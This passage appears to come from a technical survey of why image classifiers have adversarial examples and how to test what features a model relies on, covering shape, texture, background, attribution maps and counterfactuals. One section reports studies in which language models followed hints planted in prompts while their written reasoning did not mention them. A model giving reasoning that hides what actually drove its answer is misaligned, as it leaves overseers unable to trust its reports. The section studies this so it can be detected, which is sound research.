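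A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces that meet at creases. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised a way to find every crease along a straight line between two images. They compared the line from a test image to an adversarial copy with the line to a randomly altered copy. The adversarial line crossed many creases, so the image and its adversarial copy were not on the same linear piece, and it usually crossed more than the random line did. For ordinary networks on one of their two datasets, the median ratio of adversarial to random crossings was 1.36, although in a quarter of cases it was 0.99 or less. The gradient along the adversarial line also differed from the gradient at the original image by an average of over 250%.

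These measurements refute the strict version of the linear explanation, in which the network is linear all the way from an image to its adversarial copy. They are still consistent with thousands of small contributions adding up to a large change, because a function can bend many times and keep rising. They also cast doubt on non-linearity as a remedy, because networks trained to resist attacks were more linear, with up to five times fewer creases over the same distance.

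### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a failure that surprises nobody, the mistakes networks make on noisy images. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image, and a fraction μ of the noisy copies are errors. If the network's boundary is flat, its distance from the clean image is

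d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

with Φ as in the formula for randomised smoothing. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. The noisy copies themselves are much further away. Their typical distance is σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image, and for CIFAR-10 this is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. Noise spreads over all 3,072 directions, so only about 0.1 of that length points towards or away from the boundary. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into the one direction that matters and needs less than a twentieth of the length. In three dimensions a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, and the contrast would disappear.

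Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They found the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found a closer error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024.

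For noisy images, a theorem limits the distance to the nearest error without assuming a flat boundary. If errors make up a fraction μ below one half of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever shape the errors take. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance. Doubling that distance from 0.23 to 0.46 would require reducing the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already near this limit, so making them much more robust around noisy images would require eliminating almost all their errors in noise.

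The theorem does not cover clean images, which could be further from the nearest error than their noisy copies are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object that it does not explain why networks make errors on noisy images at all.

### Proofs that robustness is impossible

Ford and colleagues cite several proofs that, for certain kinds of data, no classifier that makes some ordinary errors can be very robust. For example, suppose the data themselves follow a Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each dimension. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, then at least 99% of inputs lie within 4.65σ of an error, however the developer trained it. The typical length of an input is 55.4σ, so a change of about 8% of that length is enough to turn almost any input into one the classifier gets wrong.

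Several assumptions limit how far such proofs apply to photographs. This one assumes that the data spread out evenly in every direction, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so real images vary in far fewer ways. It also doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and the distance it gives is only an upper limit, which present networks may fall far short of. Ilyas and colleagues add that developers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets, which would be impossible if geometry alone made ordinary networks as fragile as they are.

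### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues put the cause in the data. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a feature f(x) scaled to average zero, they call the feature useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed change:

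average of [ minimum over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

The hundred noisy features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues are useful but not robust.

To show that photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and run 100 steps of PGD towards it, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
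3. Label the altered image as the target class, so that a picture that still looks like a dog may have the label "frog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". The experiment was repeated on a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

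| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network was right 43.7% of the time, more than four times as often as guessing. If it had learned from the visible content of that training set, it would have called every ordinary dog a frog and got almost everything wrong. The faint perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of unaltered photographs.

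They also did the reverse and built a training set with mainly robust features. For each original image, they adjusted an unrelated image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched the original's. A network trained normally on the adjusted images had 85.4% accuracy on clean inputs and 21.9% against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. With a control set made using an ordinary network, the accuracies were 87.7% and 0%. Changing only the training data can therefore produce some robustness, though much less than adversarial training, which gave 70.9% accuracy against the same changes.

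This account also explains transfer, because two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set in which each image's target was the next class. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set.

In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained face-recognition networks to prefer non-robust features. The success rate of an attack that reconstructs faces from the training data fell from 84% to 6.5%. The networks still recognised people accurately but became more vulnerable to adversarial examples, as the theory predicts.

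### The published replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of six comments on the paper published by the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, Goh asked whether the perturbations had also slightly strengthened visible features. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets, using only features that small changes provably could not reverse. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. With the next class as the target, it reached 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so robust features do not explain the 43.7%.

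*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network can learn from a completely mislabelled training set even when the images are unaltered, and describes the original experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. The original team's reply, in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), accepts the result but attributes it to the same process. A model that links green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on that label can learn the link, which often holds for real frogs.

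*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is the most damaging reply to the paper's claim that adversarial examples are not bugs. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that make one network give the target label while ten separately trained networks still give the correct one. This should remove any pattern that networks in general find useful. He then relabelled the altered images as the next class and trained a new network on them, as in the original experiment.

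| Attack | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | Trained on the results: right labels | Trained on the results: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled their own network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one. A network trained on them learned to label dogs as frogs, which means it learned from the visible content and gained nothing useful from the perturbations. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, even a network trained on ordinary PGD examples learned the shifted labels better than the correct ones.

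He also built a task without any faint useful patterns. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

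Engstrom and colleagues conceded that adversarial examples can come from "bugs", such as overfitting, as well as from the dataset, and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They still claim that removing the bugs will not remove all adversarial examples, because some come from features that help classification. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that claim and strengthen the evidence linking transfer to useful features, since the new network also learned nothing useful from the examples that didn't transfer.

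### Too little data

A network may need more training examples to become robust than to become accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes of points in d dimensions, drawn from Gaussian distributions with opposite centres.

For illustration, let d be 3,072, let every coordinate of a class centre be +1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 4. The classifier uses the average of its training examples as its weights, after reversing the sign of those from the second class. These are approximate error rates on new points:

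| Training examples | No attack | ℓ∞ changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 98% |
| 10 | Practically 0% | 0.1% |

When the weights come from one example, each weight is mostly noise, but over 3,072 coordinates the noise cancels out and the small true signal adds up. An attacker can exploit every noisy weight by matching each coordinate's change to the sign of its weight, which makes the noise add up too. Averaging ten examples removes much of this noise.

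In general, a single example is enough for accuracy in this setting, while robustness to perturbations within a fixed budget requires a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. No learning method can do much better. But for points whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes the need for extra data. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is so much easier on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

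Results on CIFAR-10 suggest a shortage of training data. An adversarially trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy under attack on new images was only 47%. The later gains from extra and generated images also fit this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues regard the need for more data as a natural consequence of their own explanation, which is based on non-robust features. Adversarial training discards these features, so each image provides less usable information and the network needs more images.

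### Too few weights

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke argued in 2021 that a network also needs far more weights to fit its data smoothly than to fit them at all. Suppose the training set has n examples with d values each, some labels are noisy, and the network fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow. Its Lipschitz bound K, the fastest rate at which the output can change, must then be at least about

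√(n · d / p),

where p is the number of weights, leaving out constants and minor factors. For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. With 154 million weights this lower limit is about 1, and with 1.5 million it is about 10.

The proof assumes that the inputs are spread out similarly to Gaussian data and that the weights are not extremely large. If photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, the necessary number of weights falls accordingly. The result gives only a minimum number of weights, so a network that has enough can still be fragile, as large networks with ordinary training are. The result agrees well with Nakkiran's example of black and white images, where a robust network became fragile once it had fitted the wrong labels. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) concludes from theoretical results like these that robust training needs a lot of data and a lot of parameters.

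### Features that share neurons

Networks may represent more features than they have neurons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that this is possible when each feature is absent from most inputs. The network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' values, and these directions overlap slightly. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted effect of one feature on another is called interference.

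Suppose the direction for "toaster" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 other features, and totals below 0.5 have no effect. An ordinary picture fully activates three of these features, so the interference totals only 0.15. An attacker who activates all 40 at half strength raises the total to 40 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1, and the network responds as if it had detected a toaster. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

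*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that such crowding is normal. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 values, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 values. Some directions must therefore overlap, but this does not prove that the overlap causes most adversarial examples. Researchers showed in 2022 that interference from such overlap can cause them in toy models.

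Interference alone would hardly explain why a new network trained on relabelled adversarial images learns to recognise ordinary photographs, because the overlaps between features inside one network contain no information about what real objects look like. Interference could explain why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks if those networks arranged their features in similar ways, but it more easily explains Nakkiran's examples, which fool only one network.

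### Curved activation functions

Work on activation functions, the simple functions such as relu that a network applies between layers, addresses a narrower question: why some adversarially trained networks are more robust than others. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced relu with smooth functions whose sharpest bend they could control. One of them is

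(1/α) · ln(1 + exp(αx)),

which looks like relu with a rounded corner. Its second derivative, a measure of curvature, peaks at α/4, so a larger α makes the corner sharper.

They varied the peak curvature up to 50 and tested the networks with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was highest at a peak curvature between 4 and 10 for two network designs, three methods of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained only one network per setting, so small differences could be due to chance, but the same range was best in every case.

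Yu and colleagues think that too little curvature limits what the network can represent. Too much makes the loss very sensitive to small changes in the weights, which often goes with poor results on new images. They measured how the loss curves as the weights change, not as the image changes. Their finding may help explain why robustness learned on training images carries over badly to new ones, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks have adversarial examples.

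### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same failure, so they conflict only when someone presents one as the whole cause. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and ordinary training teaches a network to use them. An attack changes many of these patterns at once, and the effects add up as in the linear example. A shortage of data or weights could then explain why training doesn't find a smoother solution.

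| Observation | Hard to explain if the only cause is |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers cover wide ranges, and different networks share them | Isolated pockets |
| The gradient changes greatly on the way to an adversarial example | Strict linearity |
| Adversarial training makes networks fairly robust on standard datasets | High-dimensional geometry |
| Relabelled adversarial images teach a network to classify ordinary ones | Overfitting or interference |
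| Some adversarial examples neither transfer nor teach anything useful | Useful but non-robust features |

The same network can produce either of the last two observations, depending on the attack. To find out what an attack exploited, a developer can train a second network on the same data and test the adversarial examples on it. If most of them fool the second network, both networks probably rely on the same faint patterns, and retraining is unlikely to help unless it discourages their use. If almost none do, the attack probably exploited a quirk of the first network. Retraining may remove that quirk, but others may remain, since Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every image.

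## Distinguishing robustness from reliance on particular features

A network's answers can stay the same under every small change to a picture even though it relies on the wrong feature. If nearly all the wolves in its training photographs stand in snow, it may learn to detect snow. Faint noise leaves the snow visible, so the network may do well in a robustness test and still fail to recognize a wolf on grass.

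In a robustness test, the changes can affect any part of the input, and none of them should change the answer. A reliance test measures how much the answer depends on one named feature, such as an object's shape or its background. The tester changes that feature, often drastically, keeps the rest of the input as constant as possible, and checks whether the answer changes with it. Whether the feature should matter is a separate judgement, so there are four possible outcomes: the answer can change or stay the same, and either result can be right or wrong.

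| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The change should not matter | Correct | Too sensitive |
| The change should matter | Too insensitive | Correct |

A robustness test covers only the top row. A reliance test can cover either row, depending on the feature.

Tests of robustness and tests of reliance on a feature overlap when the feature should not affect the model's output. A tester can then treat all versions of that feature as a perturbation set and search for the worst one. But a failed reliance test identifies the feature responsible, while an adversarial perturbation changes thousands of pixel values at once and seldom reveals a feature that a person could name.

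### Two wolf detectors

Suppose two programs decide whether a picture shows a wolf or a husky. One, the snow detector, measures only the snow, s, which is 1 in a snowy scene and 0 on grass. It outputs "wolf" when 2s − 1 is positive. The other, the animal detector, measures only the animal, a, which is 0.55 for every wolf and 0.45 for every husky. It outputs "wolf" when a − 0.5 is positive. An attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.1.

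In a snowy picture, the attacker can lower the snow detector's score from 1 to 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the answer stays the same. The animal detector gives a wolf a score of only 0.05, which the attacker can lower to −0.05, which reverses the answer. The attacker can reverse every answer the animal detector gives but none of the snow detector's.

A reliance test changes the scene and the animal separately:

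| Picture | Snow detector | Animal detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Wolf |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | Husky |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |

If the test photographs contain only wolves in snow and huskies on grass, both programs have 100% clean accuracy. The snow detector's robust accuracy is also 100%, while the animal detector's is 0%. The tester needs the middle two rows to find out that the snow detector uses the wrong feature.

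Adversarial training on such photographs would favour the snow detector, because snow predicts the label perfectly and remains detectable under the attack. Repairing the animal detector requires a measurement that separates wolves from huskies more widely, while repairing the snow detector requires training photographs in which snow does not predict whether the animal is a wolf.

### Shape, texture and background

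In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual image classifiers, recognised objects by shape or by texture. They first removed texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but this may have been because their training had included no such images. The researchers therefore made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin.

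People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 categories. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude a substantial number of answers that matched neither.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every picture had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. The network was also more accurate on pictures with noise, altered contrast and almost every other distortion they tried, but less accurate on blurred ones. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary ones alone brought it to 76.7%. Changing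 what a network relies on can therefore improve its average-case robustness, though none of these distortions came from a worst-case search. All four networks date from 2015 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current networks.

Backgrounds are easier to change than textures. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures from the nine classes.

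| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Random guessing would give 11%. The ImageNet network's accuracy falls 20 points between the first and third rows, but 14 of those points are lost even when the object is pasted onto a suitable background, because pasting leaves rough edges and other traces. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare the second and third rows, which both contain such traces. By that measure, misleading backgrounds lower the ImageNet network's accuracy by 6.0 points and the other network's by 14.3. The researchers could not explain why the network trained on ImageNet relied less on backgrounds.

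They also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background did this to as many as 52% of the non-insect objects. Average and worst-case results can thus differ as much in a reliance test as in a robustness test.

Training on images with randomly chosen backgrounds reduced the reliance on backgrounds, but training against small norm-bounded perturbations did not. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points and lowered accuracy on backgrounds without objects to about 15%, though it also lowered accuracy somewhat on the original photographs. Making a model ignore the background is not always the right goal, because people also use the scene to recognise a blurred or distorted object.

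Even an empty background can contain clues to an object's class. A network trained only on objects against black classified 23% of the object-free pictures correctly, probably because the size of the patch that replaced the object was a clue to its class. A tester can check for such effects by using several kinds of background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes placing cut-out objects on black, on white, and on noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. If recognition differs between the three, the background is still affecting it.

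### Hints planted in prompts

A language model's prompt can also contain features that should not decide the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a method Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They added a biasing feature to the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the right answer across the worked examples, or an answer attributed to an authority figure. These features influenced the models' answers but were never mentioned in the chain of thought, the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

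The tester first asks the same questions with and without the hint to measure how often it changes the answer, then checks how often the model mentions the hint when the answer has changed. Suppose a hint pointing to option B raises the share of B answers from 20% to 60%. The hint then changed the answer to B on at least 40% of the questions. If the model mentions the hint in half of those cases, it followed the hint without mentioning it on at least 20% of all questions. As with reworded questions, the tester has to repeat each prompt to separate the hint's effect from random variation.

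In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) planted cues in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. When a cue influenced its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. All three reasoning models they tested did much better than all the non-reasoning ones, including GPT-4o. A further experiment suggested that training with reward models, which score a model's responses, may make explanations less faithful.

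All these models are now old. Chua and Evans measured only whether a model could describe the influence of a cue they had planted, so the 59% does not mean that DeepSeek-R1's explanations were accurate 59% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which cue to look for cannot run this test. *Lie to Me* also cites other work showing that a model can seem faithful while omitting key factors from its reasoning.

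The written reasoning is also a feature that a tester can change. *Lie to Me* also describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If inserting a serious mistake does not change the final answer, the model probably did not depend on that step.

### Occlusion, shuffling and gradients

A reliance test requires the tester to name a feature in advance. Attribution methods instead score every feature's importance, and for an image they usually produce a map that highlights the most important pixels. Most of these methods change the input or use the gradient.

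Occlusion replaces part of an input with a neutral value and measures how much the network's score for its answer falls. Permutation importance, which is more common for tables of data, shuffles the values in one column among the records and measures the drop in accuracy. If half of the pictures in the earlier example show wolves in snow and half show huskies on grass, shuffling the snow values reduces the snow detector's accuracy from 100% to about 50%, while shuffling the animal values doesn't change its accuracy.

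The simplest gradient method computes how much a tiny change in each feature would change the score. An attack uses almost the same calculation to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. The linear classifier from earlier sections, whose score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, shows how much the choice of method matters. For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the score is 0.1 and the answer is "yes".

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
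|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Occlusion, replacing the value with 0 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion, replacing the value with 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

A positive number in the last two rows means that the feature's actual value supports the answer "yes". The value of x₂ counts strongly against "yes" compared with 0, but slightly in favour of it compared with 0.5. Both results are correct because an importance score depends on the replacement value, so a report should state that value.

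The plain gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose a score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although reducing x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over k points on the straight line from a reference input x⁰ to the actual input:

importance of feature i = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

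If the line runs from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying the line's length by this average gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much the score rises between the two points.

### Unnatural inputs and unstable maps

Removing pixels produces pictures unlike any the network has seen, so a wrong answer may only mean that the picture is unfamiliar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it in that form.

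Permutation importance has the same problem. Shuffling the ages in a set of loan applications may produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work history, and nobody knows what a model should predict for such a record.

Hooker and colleagues turned their finding into a test of attribution methods called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR.

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture by importance, using the attribution method under test.
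2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, five for each setting, and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with that for pixels removed at random. A good ranking should lower accuracy more.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal on three image collections. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the results from 15 noisy copies of a picture, did far better. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages these results without squaring them, did not beat random removal.

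However, ROAR may favour smooth or blurry attribution maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which, for three attribution methods including integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Methods that produced smooth maps did best, and smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its result to the level of the best ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. One likely reason is that a network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch.

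ROAR also differs slightly from a test of reliance. The retrained network shows which pixels contain information that a network could use, not which ones the original network used. In an example from Hooker and colleagues, the data had 16 features that shared a common source of noise, but only four contained information about the label. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly when they removed the 12 uninformative features. With retraining, it did not fall until they began to remove the other four. They took the early drop as a false result, but a linear model can use an uninformative feature to subtract the shared noise from an informative one, so the original model may have relied on all 16.

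An attribution map can also change completely while the prediction stays the same. For example, the score 3 × max(x₁, x₂) is 1.53 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), but the gradient assigns all the importance to x₁ at the first point and to x₂ at the second.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes in real pictures. Their attack resembles PGD but follows the gradient of the difference between the old and new maps instead of the gradient of the loss. It takes 300 steps within an ℓ∞ budget and, among the pictures that still receive the original label, keeps the one whose map changed most. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear piece, which would give the attack no direction to follow, so they computed the steps with a smooth substitute for ReLU.

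Ghorbani and colleagues tested maps of pixel importance on 512 ImageNet pictures that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. Randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8/255 replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels on average, and perturbations designed to alter the maps changed them much more. In one case, such a perturbation moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it, but the network still classified the picture as "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods they compared. They also found that the direction in which a small change most affects the map tends to be almost perpendicular to the direction in which it most affects the prediction, so a network with robust predictions can have fragile maps.

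Methods that do not use gradients have the same weakness. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that adding a little Gaussian noise to an MNIST digit hardly changed the network's predicted probability but considerably changed the maps from occlusion and from LIME, which removes various pieces of an image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map in these cases still correctly describes how the network responds to tiny changes at each of the two points. But it doesn't show what the network relies on in general, and the network did not start using clouds to recognise trucks. Someone who suspects that the network uses the sky can test this by replacing the sky and checking whether the answer changes.

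### Ignoring changes that should matter

A network that is too insensitive to changes in its input keeps its answer when the right answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that made such failures easy to construct. It converts an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, without losing any information, so it can also run backwards. Only some of these numbers, the logits, determine the classification.

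The researchers combined the logits from one image with the rest of the network's output from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, for all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They could produce pictures of almost anything with those same logits. The network classified ordinary photographs about as well as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A gradient-based search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, a standard network, though the logits matched only approximately.

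One explanation is that the usual training loss rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the relevant information. Once snow predicts "wolf" well enough, the loss does little to make the network learn about the animal. Jacobsen and colleagues proposed an extra loss term that penalises the network when the values it doesn't use for classification could also predict the label.

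If the size of the change is not limited, the same picture can show that a network is both too insensitive and too sensitive. Suppose an altered picture shows a dog but has the logits of a photograph of a bird. The network is too insensitive to the differences between this picture and the bird photograph, which should matter, and too sensitive to the differences between it and an ordinary photograph of the same dog, which should not.

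The distinction becomes important when the size of a perturbation is limited. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes to MNIST digits that stay within the usual kind of norm limit but turn one digit into another. Their program searched the dataset for the nearest digit of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

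| Method and budget | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| No change | 0% |
| Program, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 21% |
| Program, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 88% |
| Program, ℓ0 (about 26 pixels changed) | 55% |

One network was proven to classify at least 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same, and for many of these digits the label should have changed.

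A budget of 0.4 is very large, since changes of 0.5 could turn any picture uniformly grey. But networks with more robustness training generally did worse on these digits, even when their training budget was below 0.1. On the digits that people relabelled at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a robust design with 60% robust accuracy at that budget. On the digits relabelled at 0.3, of which there were only about 20, an ordinary network agreed 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did.

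Tramèr and colleagues used an artificial task to explain how a network can learn to be too robust. The right label depends only on the sign of a feature x₁, which is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and in general matches the label only 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to leave out unusual cases, so x₂ might match the label 99% of the time in the collected data. A classifier that relies only on x₂, as the snow detector relies on snow, then has a robust accuracy of about 99% on that data for changes up to 0.99, even though a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ alters the right label. Outside the dataset, its accuracy is only about 50.5%.

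MNIST contains such features too. The number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, although it should reveal little about this, and even a large ℓ∞ budget does not remove the feature. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large budgets still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

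### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have led to a different answer. A bank might tell an applicant, "You would have received the loan if your income had been €3,000 higher." A smallest-change attack solves the same kind of problem, since it looks for the nearest input with a different answer.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent and ask why one seems like an explanation and the other like a trick. They answer that the changed quantities differ in what they mean to people. An applicant understands income and may be able to change it. A list of 3,072 slight adjustments to pixel values may be just as accurate about the network, but it doesn't give anyone a reason for the network's decision. Browne and Swift argue that researchers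 need to interpret what the network's inner layers represent to explain image classifiers in this way.

A counterfactual can mislead an applicant if the model has an adversarial weakness. The nearest approved application might have the same income and a postcode that differs by one digit. This helps someone testing the model, because it reveals a dependence on the postcode that probably should not exist, but it is poor advice for the applicant.

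### Sufficient features and changes that flip the answer

Explanations have a precise logical link to changes that alter the answer. For a particular input, a sufficient set is a group of features whose values guarantee the answer, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any feature loses that guarantee. A minimal flipping set is a group of features that can alter the answer when only they change, and that contains no smaller group that can do so.

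Suppose a program answers "wolf" if an animal has a long snout and either pointed ears or snow behind it. One picture has all three features.

| Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flipping sets |
|---|---|
| Snout and ears | Snout |
| Snout and snow | Ears and snow |

Each set on the left shares at least one feature with each set on the right. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this always holds. They also proved that each column determines the other, because the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every flipping set, and vice versa.

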